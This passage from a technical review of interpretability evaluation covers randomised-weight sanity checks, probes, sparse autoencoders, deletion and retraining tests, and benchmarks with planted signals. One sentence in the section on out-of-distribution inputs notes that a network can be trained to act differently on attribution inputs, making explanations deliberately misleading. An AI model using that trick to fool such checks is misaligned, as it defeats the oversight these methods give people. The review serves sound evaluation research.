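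Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether it does, never to rank methods. They also suggest fixes to the test, such as comparing only the inputs that the intact layers respond to, leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, or randomising from the input upwards. Most of these depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be universal. A simpler fix is to keep the signs of the scores. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who showed that the method then passes the cascade.

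Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. If a method passes, a version that reverses its ranking, putting the least important feature first, also passes, because it responds to the weights exactly as much. At most one of the two can be faithful. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the requirement is too weak to distinguish between most existing methods. A failure is more informative, provided the analyst has checked that randomising the weights changed the outputs and that the task leads the two networks to rely on different features.

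### A random language model that seems to detect sentiment

For probes and hidden features, the analyst compares scores instead of pictures. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some spots matched by chance because the analysis tested a great many without correcting for their number.

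In the machine-learning counterpart, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early language model, with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and calculated the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences more accurately than guessing.

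Chance can account for some of the correlations, since about 5 in 100 unrelated components will pass that threshold. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network produces different activations for different words, such as "awful" and "wonderful", and the probe can learn which activations go with which label. The network passes on information from the text but has learned nothing about sentiment.

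To deal with such findings, Méloux and colleagues propose a hypothesis test. The analyst runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ random ones, including training a new probe for each. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score and $T^{(b)}$ the score of random network $b$. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach the 0.05 threshold. If one random network does as well, $p$ rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 random networks.

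The comparison also changes how large a finding looks. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and 70% on networks with random weights, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe beats guessing by 30 percentage points, but training accounts for only 10 of them.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of probe, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the gap grew in the later layers and a single random network that scores well by chance is enough to prevent significance. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing.

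The last probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and randomised the layers that follow. This tests whether those layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain, which is harder to show than that the whole model has learned something. The final layers did pass, at about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The test can therefore confirm findings as well as reject them, but the researchers still call it "a very low bar".

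### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question, because people usually judge them by whether their features are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

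- the trained model;
- a copy with all weights redrawn, using the same mean and variance as each set of trained weights;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word got new random numbers as its embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each one from texts that activate it. The same model then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations were similar for trained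 and random versions in many settings. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not grow, which suggests that their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

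Users of sparse autoencoders have pointed to this difference. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter argues that a feature for a single token is the easiest kind to describe, because "activates on this token" predicts it almost perfectly, so random networks could score well on trivial features alone. The commenter had also found a feature that tracks a token's position in the text, and would not expect to see it in a random model.

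The thread also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a small model with random weights. Its researchers found many single-token features, such as one for "file". They couldn't make much sense of the others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of words alone does.

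Heap and colleagues report measurements that support this reply, and they agree that some features clearly come from learned computation. But this defense of sparse autoencoders depends on the usual score being a poor measure of what they find. Someone who claims that a feature reflects learned computation therefore needs to show more than a high average score, for example that autoencoders trained on copies of the model with randomized weights contain no similar feature.

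### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Before that, they tested whether autoencoders find the right features in artificial data, where the features are known. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. The autoencoders had room for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data.

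All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which normally counts as a good result. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, and nearly all of those were among the most common. TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

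This is another failure of identifiability, because many different sets of 3,200 directions can approximately rebuild the same activations in 100 dimensions. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features in *SynthSAEBench*, and they also found that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on these data, TopK again came closest to the true features.

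For the comparison on real activations, they used the two halves of an autoencoder. The encoder determines which features are active for an input, and the decoder holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. They trained three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle);
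- a frozen encoder, whose random weights stay fixed while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The restricted versions scored close to the fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. If these usual metrics measured learned features, the fully trained autoencoder should have scored much higher.

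But these figures come from different restricted versions, and no single version matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
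| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test transfers feature values from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. It then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris, and averages the two results. An edit that did nothing would fail the first check, pass the second and score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. On a later layer, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so it means very little that the restricted versions scored nearly the same there.

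Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Across three training runs and several models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting value. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so the decoder could learn to point partly towards real features. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine with such a feature from about 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and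 single-feature probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance therefore remains when the decoder is much less free to learn, although 0.31 is still far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions.

Some of the small gaps may also reflect imprecise metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference that two single runs can reliably detect. For single-feature probing, this threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, reduced it to 0.004. These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation, and retraining the autoencoder adds more noise. On two other benchmarks in the same suite, scores at some settings fell during training, as if an untrained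 autoencoder were better than a trained one.

Chanin, who develops sparse autoencoders, concludes that the field needs better benchmarks and can build them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, without rejecting the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it on the same data, repeat the comparison with several random seeds where possible, and report the gap for each metric separately.

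## Remove inputs and measure the change in output

An attribution method that passes the check on random weights responds to the network, but it may still rank the inputs incorrectly. An analyst can test the ranking by removing the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording how quickly the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test has five steps:

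1. Rank the features of an input by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with its baseline value, then the second as well, and so on until only baseline values remain.
3. Run the network after each replacement and plot the output against the number of features replaced.
4. Calculate the area under the curve. A small area is good, because the output should fall quickly when the most important features go first.
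5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random orders, and average the results over many inputs.

The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features one by one, also from the top of the ranking. The output should rise quickly, so a large area under the curve is good. In effect, the two tests measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every cut-off instead of at one. Sarpong and Commey credit both curves to the 2018 paper that introduced RISE. This method hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible.

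An area means little unless it is compared with the areas for random orders, because it also depends on the network's output for the original input and for the baseline values.

### What replaces a removed feature

Take a network that computes $s = 2x_1 + x_2$ and a patient with the values (1, 3), so the output is 5. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$. Now suppose the average patient has the values (0, 2.5). Replacing a feature with its mean lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ but only by 0.5 for $x_2$, so the ranking flips. The deletion curves flip with it:

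| Baseline | Order of removal | Output at the start and after each removal | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 5, 3, 0 | 5.5 |
| Zero | $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 5, 2, 0 | 4.5 |
| Mean | $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 5, 3, 2.5 | 6.75 |
| Mean | $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 8.25 |

Random orders would average 5 when zeros replace the removed inputs and 7.5 when means replace them. For the same network and patient, an explanation that puts $x_2$ first therefore scores better than a random order in one test and worse in the other.

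Both results are correct. Replacing $x_2$ with zero measures what it contributes compared with having none of it. Replacing it with its mean measures the effect of this patient's difference from the average, which is small for $x_2$. The analyst has to decide which comparison the explanation is about, and the test should use the same baseline as the attribution method.

The choice of baseline can also determine which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear models. When zeros replace the removed features, the best possible order ranks features by weight times value, which is 2 and 3 in the example. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, RISE and occlusion all produce that order. Plain gradients rank by weight alone, which is 2 and 1, so they reverse the order and would score worse.

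They also conclude that gradients are optimal when the analyst adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it, but the proof has a sign error. This noise raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the largest area, not the smallest. Their wider point still holds. The noise changes the output by half the weight on average, whatever the feature's value, so a test with this baseline depends only on how a method orders the weights.

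Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a deep network that classifies images. They used 11 baselines, including a single colour, added noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods on the deletion test changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the baseline. The ranking on the insertion test changed much less, but for a reason that makes it less trustworthy.

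### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Replacing features can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the network's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, even if the network did not rely on the replaced features.

Suppose again that two genes have equal values in every patient, and that a network computes

$$s = x_1 + 10\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

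The second term is 0 for every patient, so the prediction always equals gene 1. For a patient with both genes at 3, setting gene 1 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0. Setting gene 2 to zero raises it from 3 to 23. By the size of the change, gene 2 is far more important, but it did not affect this prediction or any other the network has made for a real patient. Training could not correct the second term because it never affected the output.

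Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline values, so an attribution method scores well if it brings the image close to the training data in a few steps, whichever baseline the analyst chose. This explains why the rankings were steady, but it also means their steadiness isn't evidence that they are correct.

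Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 baselines and 12 methods and found that the result still depended on the baseline.

A good baseline should remove information while keeping the image close to the training data, and none of the usual baselines did both. Those that lowered the network's class scores more also pushed images further from the training data. Even images made entirely of baseline values often led to confident predictions, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still affect the network's output.

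A generative model could fill the gap with realistic content, but it can put back what the analyst wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The explanation correctly ranks the snow as the most important feature, the analyst removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output stays the same, so the explanation fails the test even though it is correct.

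One proposal is to use a separate baseline for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations just before the last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. This baseline balanced removing information against keeping images familiar to the network better than the others did. However, an image with near-zero activations scores well on both measures almost by construction, so the result does not establish that the new baseline ranks attribution methods correctly. The optimiser may also miss the best image, and two networks tested this way no longer share a baseline.

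A developer can exploit the same weakness to make attributions deliberately misleading, by training the network to behave differently on the unfamiliar inputs used to compute them.

### Retrain the network after removing features

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which tests an attribution method by training a new network on altered inputs. The analyst computes an explanation for every example in the dataset, replaces the top-ranked features in each, and trains the new network on the result. If accuracy falls much further than when the same number of features are replaced at random, that counts in favour of the attribution method. Because the new network was trained on altered inputs, the fall can't be explained by the inputs being unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than choosing features at random.

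ROAR retrains the network after removing inputs, so it tests a different network from the one being explained. Network A from the first section used only gene 1, although gene 2 had the same values, so a faithful explanation attributes its output to gene 1. If the analyst removes gene 1 and retrains, the new network uses gene 2 and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible result.

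*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second problem, called the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores and leaves those with negative scores, although a strongly negative feature may be very informative. Suppose 80 photographs of tigers and 20 of cats show stripes, which count for "tiger" and against "cat". ROAR deletes the stripes from the tigers but leaves them on the cats. Cats then make up all of the striped animals instead of 20%, so the new network can learn that stripes are a perfect sign of a cat.

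A feature can get a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Image classifiers usually convert a raw score for each class into probabilities that sum to 1. If two classes have equal raw scores and a feature adds 1 to the correct class's score but 2 to the other's, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The feature's attribution is therefore negative for the probability, although it is positive for the raw score.

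Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the top-ranked features and replacing the rest, so that a good ranking gives high accuracy after retraining. To stay closer to the original network, they also propose a version that freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the last layer, which converts the activations into class scores. This version uses a tenth of the training examples and far fewer passes through them, making it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Another test removes the features with the largest positive or negative scores and again retrains only the last layer.

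The table gives their results for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 90% of the pixels replaced. The original network was 94.4% accurate. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (low is better) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain everything (high is better) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
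| Keep the top 10%, retrain the last layer (high is better) | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Remove the 90% with the largest scores of either sign, retrain the last layer (low is better) | 19.1% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.7% |

All three methods look worse than random under ROAR and better than random when the analyst keeps the top pixels. But comparing the first two rows casts doubt on both tests. ROAR leaves the 10% of pixels with the lowest scores, and for gradients and SmoothGrad, networks trained on those pixels did about as well as networks trained on the highest-scoring 10%. One likely reason is that the choice of pixels depends on the class, so the pattern of kept pixels can itself reveal the class. Beating random in the second row is therefore weak evidence that the top of the ranking is correct.

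Keeping only the named features and retraining every layer also tests a different network from the one being explained. An analyst who wrongly said that network A relies on gene 2 would keep that gene, train a new network on it and get perfect accuracy. Freezing network A's hidden layers fixes this case, because if they ignore gene 2, they pass no information about it to the last layer and accuracy collapses.

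However, the frozen layers again receive inputs of a kind they were not trained on. With random pixels, accuracy fell from 63.3% after full retraining to 19.1% when only the last layer was retrained. Retraining more of the network reduces this problem, but the analyst then learns less about the original network.

Cai and colleagues treat Integrated Gradients' first place as evidence that their tests work, because theory led them to expect it. This is partly circular, since the tests are meant to check the theory. Integrated Gradients also used the same baseline that replaced the pixels, and in the linear models a match of this kind was enough to decide which method won. But Integrated Gradients does not always do well on the tests, and on Swin, a larger image network, it was barely distinguishable from random.

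They suggest effects may cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For example, the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is 0 everywhere on the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0, although setting just one of them to 0 would raise the output to 1. Adding noise along the path improved the results on Swin.

### Keep the same amount of text

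For text, attribution methods also differ in how many words they score highly, which can distort a comparison. One pair of metrics for language models uses the scores as probabilities. The first metric keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, sets the embeddings of the rest to zero, and measures how close the model's next-word predictions stay to the originals. The second removes words with those probabilities and measures how far the predictions move. A method that gives higher scores keeps more words in the first metric and removes more in the second, so it has an advantage in both.

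The advantage of keeping more words can be large. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applied the metrics to film reviews and the language model Llama. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients kept 18 to 21. On the first metric, random scores got 0.132, beating all six established methods, which got between 0.032 and 0.089.

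Their remedy is to fix the expected share of words, $\pi$, in advance. For a text of $m$ words with scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, they raise every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives the squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.6 words on average and the second only 1.08. For $\pi = 0.4$, the first method's scores stay the same ($\alpha = 1$) and the second method's scores are replaced by their square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$). Both methods then have the same scores and get the same result.

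Huang and Chan varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the resulting curve for two language models and five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, all eight attribution methods beat random scores on average. When they removed those words, three methods fell below random on one model and two on the other. Most methods had an advantage only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods give the wrong words the highest scores.

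The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models when the test removed words. On one model, this lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while no score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, the two best methods would be raw attention weights and value zeroing, which blanks out one word's internal representation at a time. Both scored below random when averaged over all five datasets.

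Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs remain unfamiliar. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a sentence with some embeddings set to zero may not resemble any natural text.

### Train the network to handle missing inputs

Madsen and colleagues propose to deal with the problem during training. They require the network to have trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses, a condition they call validity. They also require attribution scores to predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance.

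The language model Steerling-8B is trained to predict words that have been replaced with a special mask token. The share of masked words varies randomly from none to all, so text with masked words is an ordinary input for the model. Most language models learn to predict the next word from intact text, so they have no comparable way to represent a missing word.

With such a model, an analyst who masks a word can be much more confident that the change in output comes from losing that word. Madsen and colleagues compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. They say that the path runs through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends. The points in between mix the embedding of a word with that of the mask. Masking the word outright avoids these mixtures, which the model never saw in training.

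A mask also marks a word as unknown rather than absent, and the model has learned to predict unknown words from their context. Masking an important word can have little measured effect if the model can infer the word from the rest of the sentence.

Validity makes a deletion test meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution scores will pass. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues define concern the model's internal concepts, not its input scores. The approach also requires control over training. Earlier work that they build on added masked inputs when fine-tuning an existing model. This takes less compute, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

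### What to report

Because faithfulness metrics can disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise using several and reporting where their results differ. For each removal test, readers also need to know:

- which output the analyst measured, since a feature can raise a class's raw score and lower its probability;
- what replaced the removed features and why, with results for at least one other baseline;
- whether the ranking used the signs of the scores or only their sizes, and how many features each step removed;
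- the results for random orders and how much they varied;
- how far the altered inputs were from the training data, and how much of the score came from the most unfamiliar ones;
- after any retraining, which layers changed and on how much data, with results for both keeping and removing the top features;
- where scores served as probabilities, the expected share of the input that remained.

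## Test the method on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers also test explanation methods on networks in which they have planted a signal or mechanism to serve as ground truth. They confirm that the network uses what they planted, run the method and measure how much of the planted part the method finds. This lets them compare the explanation with the right answer, which removal tests can't do because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary trained network.

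### Recall, precision and stability

Recall is the share of the planted parts that the explanation reports, and precision is the share of the reported parts that were planted. Suppose 10 of 1,000 genes determine a simulated outcome, and an explanation lists 20 genes, including 8 of the 10. Its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.4. Listing all 1,000 genes would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, so recall and precision can only be interpreted together, for a stated list length.

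The analyst measures stability by training replicate networks (same architecture and data, different random starting weights) and recording how much recall and precision vary between them. Many studies instead measure how much the importance scores vary. Low variation in the scores alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since an edge detector gives the same picture for a given image whichever network is being explained.

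Planting a signal is often easier than confirming that the network uses it. If every X-ray of a cancer patient has a watermark, a network may still rely on the tumour. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds on planted backgrounds. Its designers had assumed that the background was the correct explanation, but a network trained on these images was also accurate when shown only the animal.

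To fix this, they weaken the original signal. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. A network that ignores the watermark can't be right more often than $\max(r, 1-r)$ on average. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random with respect to the original signal, so a network with 95% accuracy has to be using the watermark.

### Planted variants in UK Biobank

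In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from the DNA of about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database. The inputs were more than 500,000 genetic variants, each coded as the number of copies of the rarer version (0, 1 or 2). They first adjusted the heights for age and sex.

They compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients. The baseline value was the most common genotype at each variant. They also ran every method with SmoothGrad. For each variant, they averaged the size of the scores over about 33,000 participants held back from training.

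To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants whose values correlated weakly with height. Even the strongest accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation. There were 100 of each type:

- additive, where each copy adds the same amount;
- dominant, where one copy has the full effect;
- recessive, where only two copies have an effect;
- epistatic, where the combination of two variants matters and neither does alone.

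The table gives recall within the top 1% of variants, where a random ranking would score 0.01. The last row shows results for a genome-wide association study (GWAS), the standard linear test of one variant at a time. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP scored almost exactly the same as Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
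| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reynolds and Pan attribute SmoothGrad's improvement to noise reduction, but the baseline probably matters too. Between 86% and 90% of participants carried no copy of a given dominant variant. Their genotype equals the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives the variant a score of exactly 0 for them, which lowers its average. Plain gradients don't have this problem, and SmoothGrad's noise moves the inputs off the baseline. If this is right, the 0.39 doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is unfaithful, because a rare variant contributes to few predictions even if its effect per copy is large.

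The epistatic result is harder to interpret because either the methods missed most of the pairs or the network never learned them. The paper reports no separate check of which planted variants the network uses. Shuffling one variant of each pair among the participants would help to distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should fall if the network relies on the pairs. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* avoided this ambiguity in an older experiment with simulated DNA. A sequence counted as positive only if it contained two specific short patterns, and the network classified every held-out sequence correctly, so it must have learned the combination.

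For precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling real genotypes among participants, which keeps each variant's frequency but breaks its link to height. They assume that the top of the ranking contains as many irrelevant real variants as decoys, so

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top } K}{\text{real variants in the top } K}$$

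The top 1% for plain gradients contained about 10,795 real variants and 908 decoys, a precision of 0.92. The other methods reached a precision of 0.77 without SmoothGrad and 0.85 with it. In the top 10%, precision fell to 0.51 for plain gradients and 0.37 for the other methods without SmoothGrad.

This precision measures how well an explanation identifies what affects height, which is not quite the same as how faithful it is to the network. A network can memorise decoys during training, and a faithful explanation would then list them. A low score may therefore result from what the network learned rather than from a flaw in the explanation method.

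To measure stability, they trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's importance by its mean. The median of this ratio was 0.38 for plain gradients and about 0.45 for the other methods. SmoothGrad lowered the latter to 0.43. The caption of a supplementary table, however, describes plain gradients as the most variable method, apparently because the table uses standard deviations that are not divided by the mean.

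Recall and precision were each measured on a single network, so we don't know how much they would vary if the network were retrained. In the top 1%, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad found 244 of the 400 planted variants and plain gradients found 234, a gap small enough that retraining might reverse it. Plain gradients had the paper's highest composite score, 0.66 against 0.64 for the other methods with SmoothGrad, but this ranking depends on giving recall, precision and stability equal weight.

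### Planted shortcuts in text and images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text by inserting artificial tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label, and in another, it did so only if a second token was also present. Networks trained on the altered data reached nearly 100% accuracy on new texts with planted tokens, while networks trained on the original data got 50%, so the higher accuracy must have come from the planted tokens.

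They then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens highest. They looked at only as many top tokens as they had planted, so precision and recall are equal. The table shows the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
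| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Gradient times input looks perfect on the LSTM with one token but fails on BERT. Small changes in settings also affect the score. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, and taking their mean instead of their overall size lowered the score on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, using the mask token as the baseline instead of zeros raised the score from 0.29 to 0.71. These results come from a single training run, but the differences are too large to ignore. An analyst explaining BERT should test the method on BERT with the settings they plan to use.

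Image methods also miss much of the planted signal. Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled bird photographs and altered one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so almost all the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution there, but a random map would have scored 40% because the region covered that much of the image on average. The methods also found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can base a prediction on either.

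In all these tests the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't suspect a shortcut. The researchers planted a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on this shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as defective if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class linked to the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

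The attribution maps highlighted a tag in the image whether the network used it or ignored it. On hand X-rays, the gradient maps' similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.65 for the defective network and 0.56 for the normal one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

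They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the defective network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

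The difficulty comes partly from which images people examine. Even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag in an image that has none. Still, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of particular training images, where the shortcut is visible even if the new image lacks it. They found planted patches that ordinary attribution missed.

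Software can also search many explanations for recurring patterns. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five planted sounds. The networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of the four, described the other (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the 2022 result applies more to people inspecting single maps than to explanations in general.

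### Networks that run a known program

A test of circuits needs a network whose inner workings are known, because planting a signal in the data doesn't determine which parts of the network will process it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with layers that process each position separately.

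One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", one layer marks the positions 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each variable has its own place in the activations, so the researchers know what every part does.

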